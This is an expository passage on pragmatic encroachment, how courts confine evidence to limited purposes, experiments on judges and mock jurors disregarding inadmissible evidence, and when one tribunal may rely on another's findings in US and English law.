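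Some philosophers extend the point from knowledge to belief, which Bratman thought should not vary with context. Robert Nozick suggested, very tentatively, that he believed a new colleague was no danger to children when he was merely listing the people in his building who met that description. When he needed someone to look after his own child for two weeks, he began to consider how probable it was. Clarke, in *Assertion, Belief, and Context*, argues on different grounds that a person may believe something in one context and not in another without changing her mind, because different possibilities are under consideration. He concludes that describing what someone believes would take a separate list for each context.

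If pragmatic encroachment is correct, a shared file that records what the company knows would have the same problem. The entry "the company knows that she has back trouble" could be true when the company is buying her a chair and false when it is deciding her insurance claim, even though nobody had edited the entry or learned anything new. The file would have to state what was at stake when someone made the entry, or describe the evidence without using the word "know".

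### How to launder knowledge

John MacFarlane raised an influential objection to pragmatic encroachment in *Knowledge Laundering* (2005). In Piñeros Glasscock's slightly modified version, Arnold and Beth share a car and have the only keys to it. Beth is out, deciding whether to insure the car, so a lot depends for her on whether it is in the driveway. Arnold only wants to go shopping, and he phones Beth to ask whether the car is there. Because of her stakes, Beth does not know that it is, but she knows she hasn't moved it and tells him so. Arnold concludes that the car is in the driveway and, since little depends on this for him, thereby knows it.

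Two hours later, Beth starts to worry about the insurance again. She phones Arnold, expecting him to be at home, and asks whether the car is there. He is out, but he tells her the car is there, and she believes him. If people can pass on what they know by telling others, Beth now knows that the car is in the driveway, even though the only evidence she has received is her own.

The objection depends on two assumptions that cannot both be true in such a case. According to pragmatic encroachment, a person with little at stake can know something that a person with the same evidence and more at stake does not. According to the usual principle about testimony, a hearer who responsibly believes a knowledgeable speaker also comes to know. The same conflict arises within one person. Someone with nothing urgent to deposit passes the bank one afternoon and knows that it will be open tomorrow. That evening,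 a friend offers him an exceptional investment, for which he needs the money in his account by Sunday. He should no longer count as knowing, but if memory preserves knowledge, he could regain it by recalling his earlier conclusion. A company that stored "she has back trouble" when it bought the chair, and looked it up for the insurance claim, would be doing much the same.

Some philosophers have concluded that pragmatic encroachment is false. Its defenders can reply that Beth was irresponsible to take Arnold's word when so much depended on it. But she thought he was at home and could look out of the window, which would have made his word good new evidence. Her mistake gives defenders another reply to the driveway case, since almost all philosophers agree that a belief resting on a false assumption of this kind is not knowledge, whatever the stakes. That reply does not work for the bank case,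 where the man who remembers his afternoon has made no mistake.

Piñeros Glasscock replies more generally that the simple principle about testimony was wrong anyway. In his example, Edmund distrusts mechanics and searches carefully until he finds an honest one, Smith. Smith dies, and his twin brother Jones takes over the shop without Edmund's noticing. Jones knows that Edmund's car needs a new belt and tells him so. Edmund believes this responsibly, but only because he thinks he is talking to Smith, so he does not know it. Similar cases arise for almost any requirement for knowledge when the speaker meets it and the hearer does not. Piñeros Glasscock therefore restricts the principle so that a hearer gains knowledge only if she also meets every other requirement. Anyone who thinks that stakes matter can add the requirement that the hearer's stakes not be too high for the evidence, in which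 case Beth does not know.

This removes the contradiction but gives no reason to include stakes among the requirements. It also demands more of the hearer. Beth can tell whether she meets the restricted principle only if she can compare her stakes with the evidence behind Arnold's answer, and she can't learn what that evidence is from "it's in the driveway". If he had added "because you said you hadn't moved it", she would have seen that she had learned nothing and, on Jeffrey's approach, left her probability unchanged. In a shared file, a note of the source would serve the same purpose.

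### One standard for many users

Other philosophers think that a shared stock of knowledge needs a shared standard, because many people draw on it. Edward Craig argued in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990) that people need the concept of knowledge to pick out good informants. At first, someone may only want an informant who is good enough for her immediate purpose. But people also gather information before they know how they will use it, and they recommend informants to others whose needs and tolerance for risk they cannot foresee. Over time, they have reason to reserve the word "know" for informants reliable enough for almost anyone, including people with a lot to lose. On this account, the standard does not change when one person has more at stake.

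David Henderson gives a related account in *Gate-Keeping Contextualism* (2011), on which saying that someone knows something certifies her as a source for some community. A group with one project can set its standard by what that project requires. A community such as a science supplies results to people with all kinds of projects, so its gatekeepers should apply a high standard. On Henderson's view, the office that buys chairs could keep its own file at a low standard, but it should not copy the contents into the company's general records without rechecking them.

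Stephen John applies similar reasoning to public science in *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication* (2015). His main case is research on neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides suspected of harming bees. A scientist advising one client privately can take that client's interests into account, but one addressing the public cannot do this for everyone, because farmers, beekeepers and regulators would each want a different standard. If scientists set the standard by their own values, readers who did not share those values could not tell how far to trust the results. John therefore favours one fixed, high standard for public claims, so that people with different interests can all rely on what scientists assert. His reasons are partly ethical and political, but they support a general policy and do not require a scientist to weigh the consequences of each new claim.

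Jeffrey had rejected the strictest standard in 1956, arguing that it would be wrong for everyone whose needs were less strict, such as the veterinarian with the monkey. How much this matters depends on how people interpret a missing entry. Suppose that a shared file admits only claims that are at least 95% likely, and that the submitted claims' probabilities are spread evenly between 50% and 100%. Nine in ten claims would be left out. The chair office, which needs only 50%, would do best to accept every submitted claim, at an average loss of 0.25 units per claim, counting each mistake as one unit. If it treated every missing claim as false, its average loss would rise to about 0.65, because most of the claims it refused would be true.

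The chair office can avoid that loss by treating a missing claim as undecided and taking the employee's word, as it did before. A file with a high standard is therefore useful as a list of things most people can safely rely on, provided nobody reads it as a list of everything worth acting on. Even with such a file, Hugh would do better to join the queue, because an entry that only just met the 95% standard would leave a one in twenty chance that the bank was closed.

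## How do courts confine evidence to one purpose, and do people comply?

A company can keep separate files for chairs and insurance, each with its own standard, but the same jurors often have to answer several questions at one trial. Evidence may be admissible on one question but not another. American judges often let the jurors hear such evidence anyway and tell them what they may use it for.

In the federal courts, *Rule 105* of the Federal Rules of Evidence (2010) applies when evidence is admissible for one purpose but not another, or against one party but not another. If a party asks, the judge must restrict the evidence to its proper scope and explain the restriction to the jury in a *limiting instruction*. *Evidence for Limited Purpose*, a Ninth Circuit model instruction for federal judges in the western United States, has blanks for the evidence and its purpose. The judge fills them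 in and tells the jurors to consider the evidence "only for that limited purpose and not for any other purpose". The instruction is much like a spoken scope tag, though the judge need not give a reason for the limit.

Judges usually tell jurors to use evidence for only one purpose when a lawyer asks them to. *Limited Admissibility*, a UNC School of Government guide for North Carolina courts, describes a case from that state in which the defence could not complain on appeal about a missing instruction because it had never asked for one. Lawyers sometimes have good reason not to ask, because an instruction can remind jurors of the evidence and suggest the forbidden use to them, as Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski note in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005).

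### Permitted and forbidden uses

Suppose the police find a man with his neighbour's bicycle, and he says he meant to return it. Twice last year he took a bicycle, claiming to borrow it, and sold it. Under Rule 404(b), the prosecutor may not use the earlier sales to show that he has a thief's character and therefore probably stole this bicycle too. She may be able to use them for another purpose, such as showing what he intended. But the two arguments are hard to separate, because the earlier sales undermine his story largely by suggesting that he tends to do this.

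Some courts have tried to keep permitted and forbidden uses of evidence apart by asking for the reasoning as well as the purpose. In *United States v. Gomez* (2014), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that a prosecutor must be able to explain how a past act bears on the permitted question without relying on the defendant's tendency to commit crimes. Since 2020, Rule 404(b) has also required federal prosecutors to give the defence written notice of the purpose and the reasoning that supports it. This helps the judge decide whether to admit the evidence, but jurors still have to reason about it correctly. The same court conceded in 1986 that telling jurors to draw one inference and not the other was like telling someone not to think about a hippopotamus.

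If a company offers an injured customer $50,000 to settle her claim, Rule 408 bars her from using the offer at trial to prove that the company was at fault or that her claim is worth at least that much. She may be able to use it for another purpose, such as answering an accusation that she dragged out the dispute. The committee that drafted the rule reasoned that such an offer is poor evidence of fault, because the company may have made it simply to end the dispute, and that people would make fewer offers if the offers could be used against them.

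A third kind of limit concerns statements made outside court. Suppose a witness heard a mechanic tell a driver that his brakes were failing. If a lawyer wants to prove that the brakes were failing, this is *hearsay*, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true, and courts generally exclude it because nobody can question the mechanic. But the jury may hear it if the lawyer only wants to prove that the driver was warned, since the warning would have alerted him to a possible problem even if the mechanic was wrong.

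Wistrich and colleagues follow the legal scholar Mirjan Damaška in dividing the rules that exclude relevant evidence into two groups. Some rules are meant to make verdicts more accurate. The limit on evidence of past crimes mainly does this, since jurors may give a criminal record more weight than it deserves. Other rules serve a different policy, even if they make verdicts somewhat less accurate. For example, a client's private admission to her lawyer may be the best evidence in the case, but courts exclude it so that clients can speak freely to their lawyers.

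These two groups roughly match the evidential and permission limits in the chair example, and Rule 408 contains some of each. The evidential match is imperfect because the employee's remark was too weak for the insurance claim, whoever assessed it, whereas a criminal record may be reliable and have some bearing on guilt, and the worry is that jurors will misjudge how much.

### Bruton and the "other person"

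American courts presume that jurors follow limiting instructions. The best-known exception comes from *Bruton v. United States* (1968). George Bruton and William Evans stood trial together for an armed postal robbery. Evans had confessed to a postal inspector and named Bruton as his partner. Evans did not testify, so Bruton's lawyer could not cross-examine him. The judge told the jurors to use the confession only against Evans, but the Supreme Court held that this instruction did not protect Bruton's constitutional right to confront the witnesses against him. The Court reasoned that a limiting instruction is sometimes not enough, because the risk that jurors will not or cannot follow it is too great and the consequences for the defendant are too serious.

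Later cases depended on how prosecutors had edited the confession. In *Richardson v. Marsh* (1987), they had removed every reference to the second defendant, and it incriminated her only when combined with other evidence, including her own testimony. The Court thought an instruction could work because it might stop jurors from making that connection. In *Gray v. Maryland* (1998), prosecutors had replaced the second defendant's name with a blank or the word "deleted", and the Court found this too close to naming him.

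In *Samia v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court allowed a subtler edit to a confession. Three men stood trial together for the murder of Catherine Lee, an estate agent in the Philippines. One of them, Carl Stillwell, had told investigators that he was driving the van when Adam Samia shot her. At trial, an agent recounted this confession without naming Samia, saying that "the other person he was with" pulled the trigger. The judge told the jurors not to consider the confession against Samia. But the prosecutors had already told them that Stillwell drove the van and Samia fired the gun, so it was not hard for them to work out who the other person was. The Court upheld Samia's conviction by six votes to three.

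The majority relied partly on history and partly on how much of criminal evidence law depends on the presumption that jurors can follow such instructions. Since *Harris v. New York* (1971), for example, a jury may use a defendant's statement to the police, taken without the required warnings, to judge whether he is a truthful witness but not whether he is guilty. This dependence gives courts a reason to keep the presumption, but it is not evidence that jurors comply. In *Richardson*, the Court had called the presumption a practical accommodation and had not claimed to be certain that it was true.

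### When the label is wrong

In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the permitted use of the evidence depended on the forbidden one. Elizabeth Rast, an analyst at a crime laboratory, had tested items that the police found with Jason Smith and concluded that they contained methamphetamine and other drugs. She left the laboratory before the trial. Another analyst, Greggory Longoni, read her notes and report, described their contents to the jury and gave what the state called his "independent opinion" that the items were drugs. The Arizona appeals court accepted this, holding that Rast's statements had been admitted only to explain the basis of Longoni's opinion and not to prove that they were true.

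The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning. Longoni had not tested anything, so his opinion had value only if Rast had done the tests she described and got the results she recorded. The Court held that when a statement supports an expert's opinion only if it is true, the prosecution is using it for its truth. The Court did not decide whether Smith's rights had been violated. The constitutional right covers only "testimonial" statements, roughly those made for use in a prosecution, and the justices left it to the Arizona courts to decide whether Rast's statements were testimonial.

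Howe reports in *Justices send expert witness question back to state court* (2024) that Justice Samuel Alito called the rule a "crippling wound on modern evidence law", which has generally let experts disclose the information behind their opinions. But he agreed that Longoni had at times overstepped.

The Court's reasoning suggests a simple test for any claim that someone used a fact only for a limited purpose, which is whether the conclusion would have the same support if the fact were false. The mechanic's warning passes this test, but Rast's notes fail it, and so would a benefits officer who wrote that the employee was disabled "in my independent view" and cited the chair record only to explain how he had reached that view.

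### Leads from a restricted fact

A person can also obey a limit on using a fact but still use conclusions or leads drawn from it, which is called *derivative use*. The main American case is *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), which concerned how much immunity the government must grant a witness to force him to give self-incriminating testimony. The Supreme Court held that the government may still prosecute the witness, but may not use his testimony or any evidence derived from it against him.

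Suppose a witness with immunity says that he hid the stolen money in a station locker. The police open the locker and find a notebook, which leads them to an accomplice who is willing to testify. Prosecutors may not use the statement, the notebook or the accomplice against the witness. They could use the notebook if they had already obtained it another way, but they would have to prove that it came from "a legitimate source wholly independent of the compelled testimony". It makes sense to put the burden on them, because the witness can't see how the investigators found their evidence.

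Justice Thurgood Marshall, who dissented, doubted that even an honest prosecutor could always meet this burden, because information may pass through hundreds of employees and one of them may have acted on the testimony without telling her. A similar problem later arose in the prosecution of Oliver North, a White House aide who testified to Congress under immunity in 1987, on live television, about secret arms sales to Iran. The prosecutors avoided the broadcasts and sealed the evidence they had already collected, so that they could prove what they had before he testified. But some of their witnesses had watched him, and it was much harder to prove what those witnesses had remembered beforehand. In 1990 a federal appeals court set aside North's convictions because the trial judge had not checked whether his testimony had affected what the witnesses said. The prosecutors eventually dropped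 the case.

In civil cases in England and Wales, the parties usually have to show each other relevant documents, including ones that damage their own case. Under rule 31.22 of the Civil Procedure Rules, the recipient may use such a document only for the purpose of those proceedings. The limit ends if someone reads the document out or refers to it at a public hearing, if the court gives permission, or if the party who disclosed it and its owner both agree. The court can order the limit to continue even after a public hearing.

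A firm that receives a competitor's price list in a contract dispute may not use it to set its own prices. The rule limits only what the firm is permitted to do with the list, which may be completely accurate. In *IG Index v Cloete* (2014), the Court of Appeal treated relying on the information in a document as a use of it, as well as copying it or showing it to somebody. But a manager who has read the list may find it hard to ignore when setting prices.

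### What 265 judges did

To test whether judges can ignore what they know, Wistrich and colleagues had 265 American judges decide short written cases at five training conferences. For each case, some judges received only the admissible evidence, and others also received something that the law required them to ignore. In most of the cases, the second group first had to rule on whether they could consider it. The table compares the judges who never saw the information with those who saw it and either excluded it themselves or had been told that it was inadmissible. The search case differs slightly because the judges only had to set aside how the search had turned out.

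| Information to ignore | Decision | Judges who did not see it | Judges who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff had asked for $175,000 to settle | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Plaintiff had asked for $10 million to settle | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Plaintiff's damaging admission to his lawyer | Ruled for the plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% |
| Sexual history of the complainant in a rape case | Convicted | 49.1% | 20.0% |
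| Plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts a defendant revealed under a promise not to use them | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| Drugs and a gun that a search had turned up | Found the search justified | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| Confession after police refused a request for a lawyer | Convicted | 17.7% | 20.7% |

In the case about the lawyer, a consultant claimed that a film studio had promised him a producer's credit. In a taped private conversation, he admitted to his lawyer that he had been too nervous to ask for one. Most judges who learned of the tape ruled that they could not consider it, but they then ruled for the consultant about half as often as judges who had never heard of it.

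Judges who excluded a piece of evidence may have differed from the start from those who admitted it, but that is unlikely to explain the result in the rape case. Forty-eight judges read the complainant's sexual history. At the comparison group's rate, about 24 of them would have convicted. Only 7 of the 35 who excluded the history convicted. Even if all 13 who admitted it would have convicted without reading it, the total would be only 20.

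Judges may also have ignored the rules on purpose to reach results they thought fair, but in the settlement case a more likely explanation is *anchoring*, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have recently seen. It is hard to see why fairness would require a smaller award to a man who had lost an arm just because he had earlier been willing to accept less. The evidence is weaker for the fraud convictions, where the difference narrowly missed the usual level of statistical significance, and the sentencing result comes from only 25 judges.

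The judges did much better in the last two cases. In one, a police officer said he could smell methamphetamine near a parked car. Some judges decided whether to grant a warrant to search the boot. Others learned that he had already searched it and found ten pounds of the drug and a murder weapon, and decided whether the search had been lawful. Knowing what was in the boot made almost no difference to their rulings. In the other case, a robbery suspect had confessed in writing and included a detail that the police had not told him. Of the 54 judges who read the confession, 53 excluded it, and those 53 convicted about as rarely as judges who had never seen it.

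These results rule out a very large effect but not a modest one. If knowing the outcome raised approval of the search by ten percentage points, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in five. Acquitting a robbery defendant is also easier in a hypothetical case than in a real one.

Wistrich and colleagues doubt that judges simply take constitutional rights more seriously than other rules, since judges also value a client's right to speak privately with her lawyer. They suggest that judges may be more careful when a higher court is likely to review the decision. Judges may also follow rules of thumb for searches, such as never approving one based on smell alone, which leave little room for the outcome to influence their decision. The study did not test either explanation.

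### An illegal tape and an inaudible one

Far more experiments have tested *mock jurors*, volunteers who read or listen to an invented trial and give a verdict. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and an instruction to ignore it did not effectively remove the effect.

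That average includes studies in which the instruction worked, others in which it did nothing, and a few in which it backfired. In an experiment from the 1950s, mock juries awarded an injured passenger an average of $33,000 if they heard that the driver had no insurance and $37,000 if they heard that he did. When the judge told juries to disregard the driver's insurance, the average was $46,000. But the experiment used only thirty juries, and later studies have not consistently found the same effect.

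Wistrich and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment in which the psychologists Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers varied the judge's reason for telling students to disregard evidence in a weak murder case. Without a recording of the defendant incriminating himself on the telephone, 24% of students convicted him. When the judge admitted the recording, 79% did. When he excluded it because the police had no warrant, 55% still convicted. When he excluded it because it was too hard to hear, 24% convicted, the same as without the recording.

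In terms of the chair example, these students respected an evidential limit but only partly respected a permission limit. The evidential limit is easier to respect because someone who thinks a tape is inaudible has no reason to believe what it supposedly contains. Someone who is told that the tape is illegal still has good reason to believe its contents, and must keep that belief out of her verdict. Soter describes this laborious task in her defence of Bratman's account of acceptance.

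A study of gossip produced a similar pattern. Participants who had heard nothing bad about a teaching assistant rated her niceness at 9.33 out of 10, while those who had heard something bad rated it at 6.58. The rating was 6.71 if the person who told them added that she probably shouldn't have said it, and 8.09 if that person said she had been thinking of someone else. So even a complete retraction undid only part of the damage. One reason may be that people immediately use new information to interpret everything else they know, and keep those interpretations after the information is withdrawn. This is a form of *contamination*, the spread of a restricted or weakly supported claim into conclusions that no longer show where it came from.

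But giving a reason does not always help. In another experiment, by the psychologist Kerri Pickel, mock jurors were worse at disregarding the evidence when the judge explained the legal ground for excluding it than when he gave no explanation.

The type of evidence also matters, though not always in the way the law assumes. In *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024) ran a series of online experiments with 1,432 Americans. They expected a defendant's past conviction to make people more likely to find him guilty, but found no significant effect even after repeatedly changing the design. Evidence from an illegal wiretap had a strong effect straight away. Several remedies, including a cash bonus for matching the majority verdict of people who had not heard the wiretap, reduced its influence but did not eliminate it.

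Most of this research concerns instructions to ignore evidence completely, one of two kinds of evidentiary instruction that Sklansky (2013) distinguishes. The other, the limiting instruction, may be harder to follow because jurors have to use a fact for one question and ignore it for the next. In a 1985 experiment by Roselle Wissler and Michael Saks, mock jurors were supposed to consider a defendant's past conviction only in judging whether he was telling the truth. The conviction affected whether they found him guilty but not how truthful they thought he was.

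### Four ways to help jurors

Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, invented a case about a shooting in a bar, with an old conviction as the inadmissible evidence. They tested whether any of four additions to the judge's instruction would work better than the instruction alone. The defence lawyer suggested that the prosecution had raised the conviction because its case was weak, the judge explained why old convictions are less relevant, the jurors promised at the start to disregard inadmissible evidence, or the jurors advised future jurors on how to do so.

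The first experiment was a *factorial trial*, in which the 322 participants were divided among all sixteen possible combinations of the four additions. This design lets researchers estimate the effect of each addition and each combination from the same participants. Of the fifteen effects tested, only that of all four additions combined was significant. With all four, 60% of jurors voted not guilty, compared with 48% with none. Fifteen tests at the usual 5% level have a better than even chance of producing at least one false positive, so a second experiment was needed to check the result.

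In that experiment, 624 new participants read the same case in one of four versions:

| Version | Voted guilty |
|---|---|
| No mention of the old conviction | 43.5% |
| Conviction mentioned, no objection | 44.7% |
| Conviction mentioned, judge's instruction only | 46.5% |
| Conviction mentioned, instruction and all four additions | 37.2% |

Sandberg and colleagues see early promise in the gap between the last two rows. The gap is statistically significant only on a test for a difference in the predicted direction, and an overall comparison of the four groups found no significant differences. A more basic problem is that the old conviction had hardly any effect to begin with, which fits what Engel and colleagues found. The experiment therefore could not show whether the additions help people disregard evidence that does influence them.

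If the additions had only made jurors ignore the conviction, the guilty rate should have been close to 43.5%, the rate among people who never heard of it. It was lower, at 37.2%. The difference may be due to chance, but a lawyer who calls the prosecution's case weak may also persuade jurors to acquit for reasons unrelated to the conviction.

### Keeping the fact out of the room

Wistrich and colleagues conclude from their review of earlier studies that people are more likely to disregard information when they can reach a sound decision without it, when it is not vivid or upsetting, and when they are not busy with other demanding tasks. The most important condition is having a reason to doubt it. Permission limits matter most when the information is true, relevant and hard to replace, which is also when people are less likely to disregard it.

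Narrowing the range of decisions a judge can make can also limit the effect of excluded evidence. In the sentencing case, federal guidelines set a range of 78 to 97 months. The judges who excluded the defendant's disclosures still gave him about eight months more on average, but a judge who stayed within the range could not have added more than 19 months. If the prosecution had been free to use the disclosures, the range would have started at 151 months. Wistrich and colleagues suggest similar guidelines for pain and suffering damages, where judges have no such limits.

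Their main recommendation is to keep the information away from the person who decides. One judge could handle settlement talks and disputes about privileged documents, and another could hold the trial. This takes more time, because two judges have to learn the same case, but the trial judge does not have to forget anything. The company could likewise have the warehouse ranking done by a manager who has never seen the chair request. It would also have to ensure that nobody had copied "should not lift heavy boxes" into the file he does see.

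## When may one tribunal rely on another's finding?

If a court finds that a driver ran a red light, people may want to use that finding again when another injured person sues him or when the authorities try to take away his licence. The second tribunal could treat the finding as settled, weigh it with the other evidence, or ignore it and hear the witnesses itself. American courts often treat such a finding as settled, while English courts often ignore it.

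### Standards and burdens

In most civil cases, the person making a claim must show that it is more likely than not to be true. American lawyers call this the *preponderance of the evidence*, and English lawyers call it the *balance of probabilities*. In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove guilt *beyond a reasonable doubt*. Courts generally refuse to put a number on this standard, but the eighteenth-century English judge William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold formula gives 10/11, or about 91%.

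A party with the *burden of proof* on a point loses on that point if the evidence falls short of the required standard. A decision that a party failed to prove a claim therefore does not establish that the claim is false.

### What makes a finding binding

Open Casebook's *Former Adjudication* compares two rules in American law about the effect of an earlier judgment. *Claim preclusion* stops someone from suing twice on the same claim. *Issue preclusion*, called *collateral estoppel* in older cases, stops a party from disputing a particular point again, even if the second case involves a different claim.

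The same point must be at issue in both cases. A finding that a shop's floor was slippery in March does not settle whether it was slippery in June. The parties must also have *actually litigated* the point, meaning that they disputed it and the court decided it. A company that ignores a $500 claim because a lawyer would cost more will lose by default, but under the usual rule the default judgment does not establish in later cases that the company was careless.

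The judgment must also have depended on the finding. Suppose a pedestrian sues a driver in a state where careless pedestrians recover nothing. The judge finds that both were careless and rules for the driver. The finding against the driver made no difference to the result, and he had no reason to appeal a case he had won. If his passenger later sues him, he can still argue that he drove carefully.

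### A reason to fight

The remaining condition is that the losing party had a fair opportunity to contest the point and enough reason to do so. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Parklane Hosiery Co. v. Shore* (1979). A shareholder, acting on behalf of the company's investors, sued Parklane and 13 of its officers, directors and shareholders over a misleading statement about a merger. Before that case came to trial, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock market, sued the same defendants over the same statement and won after a four-day trial without a jury. The investors then argued that Parklane could no longer deny that the statement was misleading.

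If Parklane had beaten the SEC, it could not have used that victory against the investors, because a judgment cannot bind people who had no chance to be heard. Courts had long thought it unfair to let someone benefit from a judgment that would not have bound them had it gone the other way. The Supreme Court had largely abandoned that objection by 1979, but it still saw dangers in letting new plaintiffs rely on a defendant's earlier loss. They might stay out of the first case on purpose, since they would gain if the defendant lost and risk nothing if it won. The defendant might also have had little reason to fight the first case. The Court cited a case in which an airline had not appealed a $35,000 judgment and later faced a claim for over $7 million. The court in that case refused to hold the airline to the earlier result.

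Repeated trials create another danger. In an example from the law professor Brainerd Currie, 50 passengers hurt in one railway collision sue separately, and the railway wins 25 cases before losing the 26th. Currie argued that the other 24 passengers should not then win automatically. If the railway was not at fault, and each jury had an independent 10% chance of getting this wrong, the chance of at least one wrong verdict in 50 would be 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%. If the first loss settled every later case, the railway would almost certainly pay people it did not owe. Someone who can search many records of the same fact and keep the most convenient one has an advantage similar to the passengers'.

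None of this helped Parklane. The SEC's allegations were serious, and private lawsuits typically follow a successful government case, so the company had every reason to defend itself fully. No earlier decision had gone its way. A jury would have heard the investors' case, but the Court held that the constitutional right to a jury did not let Parklane reopen the earlier finding. The investors still had to prove that the statement had harmed them.

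Judges sometimes disagree about how much incentive is enough. In *Gilberg v. Barbieri* (1981), New York's highest court refused to let a minor harassment conviction settle a civil suit over the same incident. A lower New York court had earlier let an assault conviction with a $25 fine settle liability in a $225,000 claim.

### When a court may reopen the point

Even if a finding meets all these conditions, a court may decide the point again. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, lists the exceptions for disputes between the same parties in section 28 of its *Restatement (Second) of Judgments*. A party can reopen a point if the law gave it no way to appeal, or if differences between the two courts' procedures justify a new decision. It can reopen a question of law if the claims are largely unrelated or the law has since changed. A party can also reopen a point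 if there is a clear and convincing need, for example because nobody could have foreseen that the point would matter later.

The exception for differing burdens of proof is the most relevant to reusing a finding in another case. It applies if the losing party had a significantly heavier burden in the first case than in the second, if the burden has moved to the other side, or if the other side now has a significantly heavier burden than before. The Restatement's example is a collision between two drivers, A and B. A sues B under a law that requires A to prove that she was not careless. She fails and loses. If B then sues A, the first judgment does not establish that A was careless, because B now has to prove that she was. If the evidence puts the probability that A was careless at exactly 50%, neither driver can prove their side, so each loses the case in which they have the burden, and the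 two results are consistent.

### Klementova's emeralds

The difference in burdens also explains why a conviction can bind the defendant in a later civil case but an acquittal cannot bind the other side. In June 1969, Francisco Farkac Klementova entered the United States without declaring a batch of cut emeralds and a ring to customs. A court acquitted him of smuggling, and the government then brought a civil case to keep the jewels.

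In *One Lot Emerald Cut Stones v. United States* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Klementova's acquittal of smuggling did not bar a later civil case for forfeiture of the goods. The two cases raised different issues, because the crime required an intent to defraud, while forfeiture required only that he had failed to declare the goods. The Court added that an acquittal may mean only that the evidence left a reasonable doubt, and a civil court could still find the same facts proven by a preponderance of the evidence.

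If the criminal standard is 91%, an acquittal is compatible with any probability of guilt below that, including 90%. A civil court needs to know whether the probability is above 50%, which it can infer from a conviction but not from an acquittal. When the trial judge acquitted Klementova, he said he thought Klementova knew that he should have declared the jewels, but he was not persuaded beyond a reasonable doubt that Klementova meant to defraud the government. A record of the verdict alone would have left out this explanation, which was what mattered in the civil case.

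The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning in 1984 to the confiscation of an acquitted man's guns, and extended it to a second criminal trial in *Dowling v. United States* (1990). A jury had acquitted Dowling over an incident in a woman's house, but prosecutors could still present evidence at his bank robbery trial that he had entered the house, because they no longer had to prove it beyond a reasonable doubt.

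### The bystander's opinion

English law also stops the same parties from disputing a decided issue again. 33 Bedford Row's *Issue Estoppel (Collatory Case)* quotes a 2020 UK Supreme Court judgment that restates this rule. But when the parties are different, English civil courts generally refuse to consider the earlier finding.

This rule comes from *Hollington v Hewthorn* (1943). Two cars collided, and magistrates convicted one of the drivers of careless driving. The owner of the other car sued, but his son, who had been driving it, died before the trial, leaving the owner without a witness. The Court of Appeal would not let the owner rely on the conviction, and he lost. It compared the magistrates' view to the opinion of a bystander, who may tell a court what he saw but not who was to blame.

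An official law reform committee later complained that the rule implied a conviction was as likely to be wrong as right. Parliament reversed the result with the Civil Evidence Act 1968. In a civil case, a court now presumes that a person with a British conviction committed the offence unless someone proves otherwise. The Act has no matching rule for acquittals.

The Act also lets courts admit earlier findings of adultery and paternity, but it does not cover other findings by civil courts, which judges still exclude. In January 2025, an employment tribunal ruled that Richard Morgan and his wife were not employees of a family farming company. Morgan also sued several relatives in the High Court over how they had run the company. The High Court judge refused to admit the tribunal's finding and decided that the couple were employees (Curtis, 2026, *A reminder of the limits of earlier factual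 findings in subsequent proceedings*). The tribunal case had been between the couple and the company, which took no active part in the High Court case, so the finding did not bind anyone there.

Judges still call another tribunal's findings irrelevant, but the modern reason for excluding them is the right to a fair trial. In a 2014 appeal about a fatal light aircraft crash, the Court of Appeal said that this right requires the judge who hears a case to decide it. Sheehan (2014), in *Court of Appeal clarifies law on expert evidence*, explains that the court still admitted the official accident report, because the rule against using those findings does not cover expert opinion. The investigators had examined the wreckage and had technical knowledge that a judge lacks.

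A practical argument also supports the rule. A second court cannot tell how much weight a finding deserves without examining the evidence, and once it has done that, it hardly needs the finding. This argument is persuasive when the evidence still exists, but much less so in *Hollington* itself, because the son had testified before the magistrates and no later court could hear him.

Criminal courts in England are somewhat more flexible. In *R v Sheikh* (2025), a man on trial for stalking a judge through an abusive blog denied responsibility for it. The Court of Appeal held that jurors could hear that a civil court had found him responsible. Green (2025), in *When are findings of a civil court admissible in a criminal trial?*, stresses that the finding did not settle the issue for the jurors, since they had to apply a higher standard to different evidence. The prosecution used the civil case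 to explain the blog's history and the defendant's motive, and did not argue that the finding was enough to prove he wrote it. The jurors therefore had to limit their use of the finding, much as they would under a limiting instruction.

A court can also presume that an earlier finding is correct and let the losing party disprove it. Soh and Stehle (2025), in *Less Is More*, propose this for American courts that handle large groups of similar injury claims. The 1968 Act already works this way for convictions, though English judges have disagreed about whether the conviction itself also counts as evidence. If the conviction only determines who has to prove what, the court is less likely to count the same evidence twice when witnesses from the criminal trial testify again.

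### Sentenced after an acquittal

The reasoning in Klementova's case is more troubling when the second decision is about prison. Police who searched Vernon Watts's home in Sacramento found cocaine in a kitchen cabinet and two loaded guns in a bedroom closet. A jury convicted him of possessing the drug with intent to distribute it but acquitted him of using a gun in relation to a drug offence. The judge still found it more likely than not that the guns were connected with the drug offence and increased his sentence. The Supreme Court allowed this in *United States v. Watts* (1997), although *Acquitted Conduct Sentencing*, in Criminal Legal News, points out that most Americans assume an acquittal ends the matter.

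The decision is correct about what an acquittal shows, since the jury had not found that the guns were probably unconnected with the drugs. It is harder to see why a probability just over 50% should be enough to lengthen a prison sentence, when a conviction requires a much higher probability in large part because of the harm of wrongful imprisonment.

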